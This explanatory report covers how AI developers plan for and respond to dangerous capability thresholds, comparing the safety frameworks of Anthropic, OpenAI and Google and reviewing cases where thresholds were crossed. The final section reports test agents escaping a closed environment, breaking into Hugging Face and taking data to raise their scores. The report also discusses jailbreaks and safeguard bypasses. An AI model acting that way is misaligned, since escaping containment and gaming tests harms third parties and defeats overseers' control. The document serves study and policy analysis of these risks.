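# Planning for the period after a dangerous AI capability is achieved

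## What does planning for the aftermath of a dangerous capability mean?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems test new models for abilities that could do great damage in the wrong hands, or if a model acted on its own. Planning for the aftermath means working out what to do once a test finds such an ability, including who may use the model, whom to warn, and how to protect everyone else before rival developers build the same thing. It also includes the longer-term question of how a society should run once machines can do most of what people do. Developers and governments have put much work into noticing a dangerous ability in time, and less into what follows.

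### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system acted on its own. One example is the ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help. Large programs contain mistakes that their makers have not noticed, and some of these let an outsider read private data or run commands on another person's machine. Finding such flaws and writing code to exploit them has long been work for skilled people. A model that does both can work around the clock, in many copies, for whoever gives it instructions.

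One such model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. When the security firm Irregular tested it, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

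The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave the same model access to a simulated company network and asked it to extract the administrator's encrypted password. Specialists had spent five months building the test. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which took an average of 15 hours and cost about $168 each, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which cites The Guardian. The network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security team watching it, so the test does not show whether the model could stay unnoticed in a real company. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought that many real company networks probably have weaker defences than the simulated one.

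A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will change how it handles a model. In the software example, the threshold might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software with no human help. A *milestone* is the event that planners build a plan around, usually the first time some system reaches a capability threshold or human-level general ability. The *aftermath* is the state of the world after the milestone, and it need not be a disaster. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that each round of work with successive models in Anthropic's Claude family had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If the same happened to most of the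 world's software, the capability would leave that software safer than before.

Developers set out their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published policy linking capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen leading firms had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. The report describes two kinds of threshold that developers apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could permit extreme harm if the developer released the model without further protection. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the model, with safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. A model can therefore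 cross a capability threshold and be released soon afterwards without breaching the framework.

Frameworks consist largely of *if-then commitments*, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". In the version described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. The primer uses the example of a model that could advise a novice on building a weapon of mass destruction. In the software example, the promise would be roughly that if a model can find and exploit flaws unaided, the developer will release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined attacker from getting that help, and will store it where thieves are highly unlikely to reach it. Part of the appeal is that people who expect the capability next year and people who doubt it will ever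 come can accept the same promise, since it requires little of the doubters beyond the testing. Both duties concern how the developer handles its own model, not the condition of anybody else's software a year later.

Both duties also depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and needs in order to run. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. As the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Even a safeguard that no prompt could bypass would then fail. The developer also cannot withdraw access once the weights are released, because the copies are on other people's machines.

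### Thresholds that developers say they have reached

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities on a scale that includes High and, above it, Critical. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. Zvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the ratings for the two models that followed in November. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated High for "AI self-improvement", the ability to contribute to building better AI systems, and is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to outsiders.

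Anthropic uses different categories. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model had reached CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

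For Mythos 5.2, in November, Anthropic again found that the model had reached neither CB-2 nor the company's threshold for automating AI research. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the CB-2 finding but disputes the one on research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate does not settle the matter because it refers to a different internal model, though Zvi considers that model reasonably close in ability. The dispute shows how much the decision that a model has crossed a threshold depends on a company's judgement of its own product.

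### Existing, being deployed and transforming society

A model can reach a threshold while almost nobody has access to it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study published in April by the research organisation RAND, separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

- *Capability existence* is the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it.
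- *Operational deployment* is the point at which the capability has become part of widely used products or workflows, before broad effects on society appear.
- *Societal transformation onset* is the point at which it begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states measurably and on a significant scale.

Language models did the primary drafting of the study, under human direction and checking, which is a reason to treat its details with care. The distinction does not depend on those details.

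The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting the capability and the other its effect on jobs. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time adoption takes and partly to the wording of the questions, so it does not measure either effect on its own.

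The delay between the first stage and the last varies widely, so planners cannot add a standard figure to the date of one to get the date of the other. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption in American factories to raise productivity across the sector. ChatGPT, which was software delivered over the existing internet, had 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI systems might shorten the delays further by helping with their own deployment. Progress from one stage to the next depends on people's decisions about price, law, safeguards and release, and a forecast of what a model can do does not predict those decisions.

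The software example shows the gap between a capability existing and the public having access to it. The AI Security Institute tested the model with its protections against cyberattack switched off, so the result shows only that the capability exists. The version that OpenAI released to the public has stricter limits, and users must pass a separate check to get its cybersecurity functions. Anthropic controls access by selling one model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Help Net Security reports that when a Fable user asks for an exploit, a filter blocks the request and an older model replies.

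So Anthropic has deployed the model to everyone but has deployed only part of the dangerous capability, though a sizeable part. Every user has been able to search source code for flaws since Fable 5.1, and customers on the Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without separate vetting.

A capability can also exist without being deployed. Some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which relays an Axios report on employees' concerns. This account is second-hand, but this situation is to be expected whenever a developer tests a model before release.

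The stages matter for planning because different harms begin at different stages. A labour market changes only when very many firms use a system, but a break-in at a hospital takes only one person with access to one copy of the model. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that safety and security measures follow what models can do, while labour and education policy can wait for visible economic effects. A security plan that starts when a product goes on sale may start too late. A plan that covers only the moment when the capability first exists leaves out who will hold it in two years and how much software will still be open to attack.

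### Four periods that "afterwards" can mean

People who talk about what happens "after" a dangerous capability is achieved may mean anything from two weeks to a century. The word covers at least four periods, and a different group would have to plan for each.

The shortest period is *the first days inside the developer*. Outsiders may not yet know that the capability exists, so the company has to plan the details. It must decide which employees may run the model, on which machines, which officials to tell, and whether the model may start work on its own successor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model in September. On 30 November, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day waiting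 period after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. During those days, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

The next stage is *the months before others catch up*, when the leading developer can give defenders a tool that attackers do not have. The developer has to choose who gets early access, but the result depends on many others. Software makers need staff to fix the flaws the model finds, and organisations have to install the fixes. Government cyber agencies have to set priorities. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, has urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, retire outdated ones and rehearse their response to an attack.

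The lead ends when a rival, or the publisher of an open-weight model, offers the same ability. Meanwhile, the leading company can itself make the ability cheaper. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6 Astra ran arbitrary code in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, released about two months later at a fifth of the price, did so in 50.5%.

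*The response to a serious accident* has no fixed place in the sequence, because the accident might happen in the first week or never. Governments hold the emergency powers, and the operators of banks, power grids and telephone networks have to keep them running or restore them. The developer has to be able to stop its model and explain what the model did. UNIAN reports that AI companies are preparing for a large-scale catastrophe that could come within six months, and that their basic scenario is a cyberattack on banks, the internet or the electricity supply. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A developer can fully keep an if-then commitment, which is meant to prevent the accident, without having settled who would restore the electricity after one.

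The last and longest period is *the order of a world with human-level or superhuman AI*, including who controls the systems, who gains from them, and what decisions people keep for themselves. No company has the authority to settle these questions, so the planning belongs to legislatures, governments negotiating with one another, and the public that has to live with the outcome. Developers still make proposals. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued on 30 November that society should limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each successive threshold. Agreement will be hard to reach while the parties have different milestones in mind. In 2024 war games cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and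 how much time they believed they had.

These periods can overlap. If AI systems began building more capable successors with little human help (*recursive self-improvement*), superhuman AI might arrive while the first developer was still months ahead of its rivals. Hashim and colleagues write that this could happen as early as the summer of 2027, by some estimates. According to Business Standard, nobody has yet achieved fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

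### A plan that works up to the milestone

A careful plan can still fail in the months before others catch up, as an invented case shows. A developer prepares for when one of its models can find and exploit software flaws unaided. It tests every model during training and has outside experts check the results. When a model gains this ability, the developer secures the weights, withholds the model from the public, and lets the makers of the most widely used programs run it on their own code for three months. It then releases the model to everyone, reasoning that the makers will have fixed the flaws by then.

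Suppose the testing works, the threshold is sensible and nobody steals the weights, but the developer set the release date by assuming, without checking, that software makers can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. If the model finds 3,000 serious flaws a month and the makers can repair only 1,000, they will have 6,000 known flaws left to repair after three months. If the developer releases the model then, members of the public could use it to find those flaws.

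Hurried repair may cause problems of its own, but the evidence is weak. In *AI #195*, Zvi mentions in passing that some organisations blamed system failures in November 2026 on the need to patch quickly, but he is openly sceptical of such explanations.

The tests for the capability worked, so better ones would not have kept the invented plan from failing. The developer should have asked the software makers beforehand how many flaws they could fix in a month, and made release depend on the number of flaws still open instead of on a date.

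## What do AI developers say they will do once a threshold is crossed?

The developer in the invented case used a date to decide when to release its model. Real developers write their conditions for release into safety frameworks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised theirs as models improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026, and OpenAI published Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025.

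Anthropic seems to have kept its July text through the autumn. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article he wrote with a bot, Zinner (2026) reports that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page on 12 November was a risk report from August.

### Who decides

Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close it is to that level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the model is still far from the dangerous level, staff may reset the alert instead. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Google's chapter on governance does not identify that body.

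At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, learn of the decision afterwards. Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

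All three companies therefore judge their own models. Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer if a Risk Report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report and publishes an opinion, but cannot block anything.

Deciding whether a company has reached that threshold takes a lot of judgment. It is reached if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic gives an example of this doubling in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall. At double the speed, two years of progress happen in one,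 so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The threshold, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define, is meant to mark the start of recursive self-improvement. In July the company added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed level or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Under this wording, AI could come to do most of the research without the threshold being crossed, if other sources of progress disappeared at the same time.

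METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

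The day before, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 fell short. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count progress it expects as well as progress it has observed. Acting on a forecast lets the company decide without waiting for results to confirm that a speed-up has already happened. But outsiders cannot check this forecast, because Anthropic has kept some of its projections for future models confidential.

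### Which safeguards follow

Anthropic lists four thresholds, each with two sets of measures. The first set is what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures on its own.

The two sets are nearly the same at CB-1, the threshold for help with a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic filters requests and answers, vets users who need looser filters, and pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards.

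The company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry begin to differ at CB-2, the threshold for help with a new weapon. The company would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detection and response. For the industry, it recommends security that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to defeat, which is roughly the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

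The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to the industry is widest for automated research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. It wants its own staff to become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that not even a malicious chief executive with full access could get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Completing its own plan would not necessarily enable Anthropic to make that argument.

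None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Anthropic limits what most users can do with Mythos-class models in cybersecurity, but none of the thresholds requires those limits.

A model reaches Google's cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause extra harm on a severe scale. For such a model, Google recommends "Security level 2+", which is meant to keep out well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees. Google accepts that foreign governments might want to steal the model, but thinks stronger security is probably not worth the lost innovation, because automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the effects of a theft.

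This is one of the few places where a framework relies on a view of what happens after a threshold is crossed, and it uses that view to justify less protection. The view may be right, because if a model both finds flaws and helps repair them, a stolen copy does less damage as repairs proceed. But the argument depends on defenders repairing flaws faster than thieves attack, and Google gives no estimate of either speed with its recommendation. The developer in the invented case made the same assumption about software makers.

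OpenAI sets safeguards for two levels of severity: *High*, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and *Critical*, for models that create an unprecedented kind of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of company frameworks, quotes passages on these safeguards from Version 2 of OpenAI's framework. They require strong safeguards before a High model is released and security controls while it is being developed. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

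Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI has since released models that it rates Critical for cybersecurity, which that rule allowed only after the company had set a standard.

Google likewise says that it may choose the specific measures when a model reaches the level, based on the threats at that time. There is a good case for waiting, because nobody in 2023 could have written a sensible list of controls for the models of 2026, and Anthropic says that it gave up such lists because they proved too rigid. But a company that waits has to write its standard under pressure to release the model, which is already finished, while customers are waiting and rivals are close behind.

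### When work stops, and what lets it restart

For a model that could help someone attack others, Google requires safeguards against misuse before outside release but not before internal use. If the model can automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. In either case, Google can keep training the model without these safeguards as long as it considers the weights secure enough. It may consider them secure enough if their protection reaches the recommended level or matches that of comparable models elsewhere.

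Crossing one of Google's critical thresholds delays a model's release but not work on the next model. The model can be released once the governance body accepts a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve only models past the threshold for automated research, so reaching CB-2 would not require the company to stop anything.

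- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- *Its competitors are careful.* It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

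Suppose instead that one rival is three months behind and has poor safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic's lead is too small, and the second does not apply because of the rival's poor safeguards. Anthropic would then have no obligation to wait, although it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is also the most likely case in a close race.

Another weakness of the first promise is that Anthropic would no longer have a duty to wait if it lost its lead, even though losing the lead would not make its model any safer. If a rival caught up, the defenders' head start and Anthropic's restraint would end at the same time.

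It is not clear whether the November prospectus statement brings either promise into force. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". However, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic presents the delay as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

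### Rivals, governments and everyone else

Each of the three companies allows itself to lower its own standard if a rival's safeguards are weak. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if an equally capable model with few safeguards is already public. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and must publicly announce the adjustment.

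Anthropic attaches more conditions. If such a comparison plays a major part in its decision to go ahead while the risk from the whole industry is high, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which they otherwise only receive.

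The reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker who already has one unguarded model gains little from a second. It is less convincing as a rule for a whole industry, because if every company measures itself against the public model with the weakest safeguards, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them, including those that could have done better. Google partly concedes this when it says its recommended security levels will work only if the entire field applies them.

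In their frameworks, developers promise little to people outside the industry. When a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments. This may include test results and Google's plans for safeguards. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days.

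No company makes the release of a model depend on whether software makers have fixed the flaws it can find, although the developer in the invented case should have done so. Anthropic points out that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that other documents and research address other effects on society. A developer also cannot force anyone to install a fix.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
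|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Specified: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Specified: leadership, with internal advice | Left to judgement: unidentified governance body |
| Safeguards | Specified in outline for four thresholds, none for cyberattacks | Specified for High; left to judgement for Critical | Specified for security of the weights; left to judgement for release |
| When work stops | Specified for two situations, both past the automated-research threshold | Specified: release at High, development also at Critical | Specified for release; training continues if the weights are secure |
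| What allows a restart | Left to judgement: a strong safety argument, or loss of the lead | Left to judgement: risks "sufficiently minimized" | Left to judgement: acceptable remaining risk |
| Highest thresholds | Absent: nothing beyond automated research | Left to judgement: Critical standard still to be written | Left to judgement: measures may be chosen on arrival |
| Rivals without safeguards | Specified: published analysis and board approval | Specified: may relax requirements, with public notice | Left to judgement: a reason to accept a release |
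| Effects outside the company | Mostly absent: advice to policymakers on new weapons | Absent | Mostly absent: may inform governments |

### Two promises that Anthropic changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped models and their safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests before building an ASL-3 model, so it would always have had a plan for the next step.

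Anthropic dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. The company said that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, so defining a whole level in advance added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

The explanation is a reasonable case for abandoning the levels, since a model may become expert in biology long before it can run a research laboratory. But Anthropic could have abandoned them and still promised to have a plan ready for whichever threshold was likely to come next. Reconsidering the list at each upgrade means planning after a model has arrived. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI keeps part of the older idea. According to *Common Elements*, companies that sign the code must define at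 least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached.

The second change was larger. In October 2024 Anthropic still said it was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed it to deploy a model past a threshold only with the stronger safeguards in place and after a further assessment confirmed they were enough. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the general commitment with the separation between company plans and industry recommendations, and with promises to delay that depend on competitors.

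Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one careful company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

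Critics reply that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had always meant the promise to depend on rivals. The objection has force because such a promise is supposed to hold under pressure from competitors. Still, a company that expects to be unable to keep a promise does better to say so beforehand than to break it, and Anthropic did say so openly. After the change, however, outsiders could no longer predict from the text that the company would stop. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but others cannot rely on it to do so.

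In exchange, the company introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding public goals against which it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met at least one of them on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards. It compared the system's performance with that of outsiders it had paid to attack its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Better attacks on its own filters are one of the measures it plans for the automated-research threshold, so that part of the plan was under way before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons.

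### How outsiders compare the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements* compares the published policies of twelve companies. In the December 2025 edition, nine of the twelve had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither.

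These figures show whether a condition exists but don't measure how hard it would be to avoid. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, so Anthropic's entry reflects a pause promise that the company dropped two months later. METR based its nine points on what the policies had in common, and none of them covers planning for the world after a dangerous model is released.

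The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades eight AI developers in six areas. A panel of outside experts assigned the grades using published material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind a C. As in the previous edition, no company scored higher than a D in "existential safety", which includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI at human level and beyond.

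The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. It also chooses the questions and the panel, and an expert who doubts that anyone could yet write a credible plan for superhuman AI will give every company a lower mark. The difference between a C+ and a C therefore means little. The low marks for long-term planning are more credible because the companies' own documents support them. Google leaves some safeguards to be chosen when the model arrives, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that reaches its last threshold.

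## What happened when developers crossed their own thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have been acting on their frameworks since May 2025, first over biological weapons and then over cyberattacks. In the two biology cases, each company strengthened its safeguards because its tests could no longer show that its model was safely below the threshold, though neither had established that its model had reached it.

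### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be released under the ordinary protections. But it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore decided to give its next frontier model the stronger ASL-3 protections even if tests had not yet shown a need for them. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to have to correct them once they were in use.

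Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under those protections about three months later. The threshold, like the later CB-1, was about whether a model could significantly help people with only a basic technical education. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they tried before. Neither finding shows that a novice could build a weapon with its help. Anthropic was still determining whether the model needed the protections, and said it might remove them if it didn't.

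Anthropic called its use of stronger protections for Opus 4 a precaution, but its policy had partly required them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that they applied to any model the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. If the policy had required stronger protections only after proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under the old ones while testing continued.

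Anthropic had also written down what the protections must achieve. Its standard for release had seven criteria, including several layers of defence, quick repair of weaknesses and rules for giving trusted users looser limits. The company chose the tools itself, relying mainly on classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones. It also paid outsiders to report "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get round the safeguards, and aimed to repair each weakness within days or weeks. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered the other three kinds.

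Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Most, such as requiring a second person to approve access, were common practice at careful companies. One experimental control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a thief a long time, giving the company a chance to notice.

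The security standard did not cover model theft by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or by employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require 5 to 10% of staff to work on security, and it reached 5.2% by counting "security-adjacent" roles. The standard's wording came from version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic finalised in the month of the launch, shortly before measuring itself against it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum on launch day, pointed out that no law obliged the company to do any of this.

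### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI publicly warned a month ahead, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology. Models at that level could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on models below that level, which let staff improve the software and fix problems in the human review of suspicious conversations. It was also investing in laboratory studies of how much AI helps novices with harmless tasks, but it did not wait for their results.

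On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

- When asked to find errors in published laboratory procedures, the agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but stayed below the median score of human experts, which was 42%.
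- On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than earlier models, all of which had already passed the human average of 40%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, set it ten hard questions that depended on a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.
- Seven invited experts thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

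OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been on the edge of the High threshold, and that a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if each looked minor. This reasoning addresses a weakness of thresholds, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never see a jump large enough to act on. It also means nobody can say which model crossed the threshold, or whether any did.

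*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, read the results as similar to o3's but noted that OpenAI was arguing for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards, rather than because it lacked the dangerous ability. This made any hole in the safeguards matter much more. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks that worked against its monitoring systems. OpenAI changed its software, enforcement and classifier training in response.

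NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the decision to act without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports the same decision for the reasoning model in GPT-5. OpenAI already had the threshold and a rule against releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, but it alone judged, at the time, that several small steps added up to crossing the threshold.

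In the June warning, OpenAI also discussed risks beyond its own products, which the frameworks rarely cover. It expected that some other organisations would take fewer precautions and that the world might soon have to live with widely available AI help in biology. It recommended better screening of synthetic DNA orders, earlier detection of new pathogens and infrastructure that can withstand biological threats. Most of these plans for the aftermath were for others to carry out. OpenAI's own contribution was a biodefence summit that July and work on giving vetted institutions fuller access to its models.

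### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

Anthropic's next restriction concerned cyberattacks, for which its policy has no threshold. In spring 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could use the model before the public could. Without a threshold, the policy also had no condition for lifting the restriction, so Anthropic had to use its own judgement to decide who would get the model and how long others would wait.

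Anthropic's decision to hold a model back from the public suited the danger better than the written policy did. Biology had a threshold, a standard and a year of practice behind it, but a different ability first led the company to withhold a model. By the autumn, Anthropic had turned the arrangement into the regular split between Fable and Mythos.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran them as AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without waiting for instructions, in a closed environment with no internet access. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, the agents escaped, worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test, and broke into its systems. They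 took information that helped them score higher.

Developers who test a model for a dangerous ability assume that it will stay inside the test environment. They let it attempt attacks there because the targets are not real. If the model gets out, the test becomes a real attack. Amodei said that smaller incidents of this kind had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

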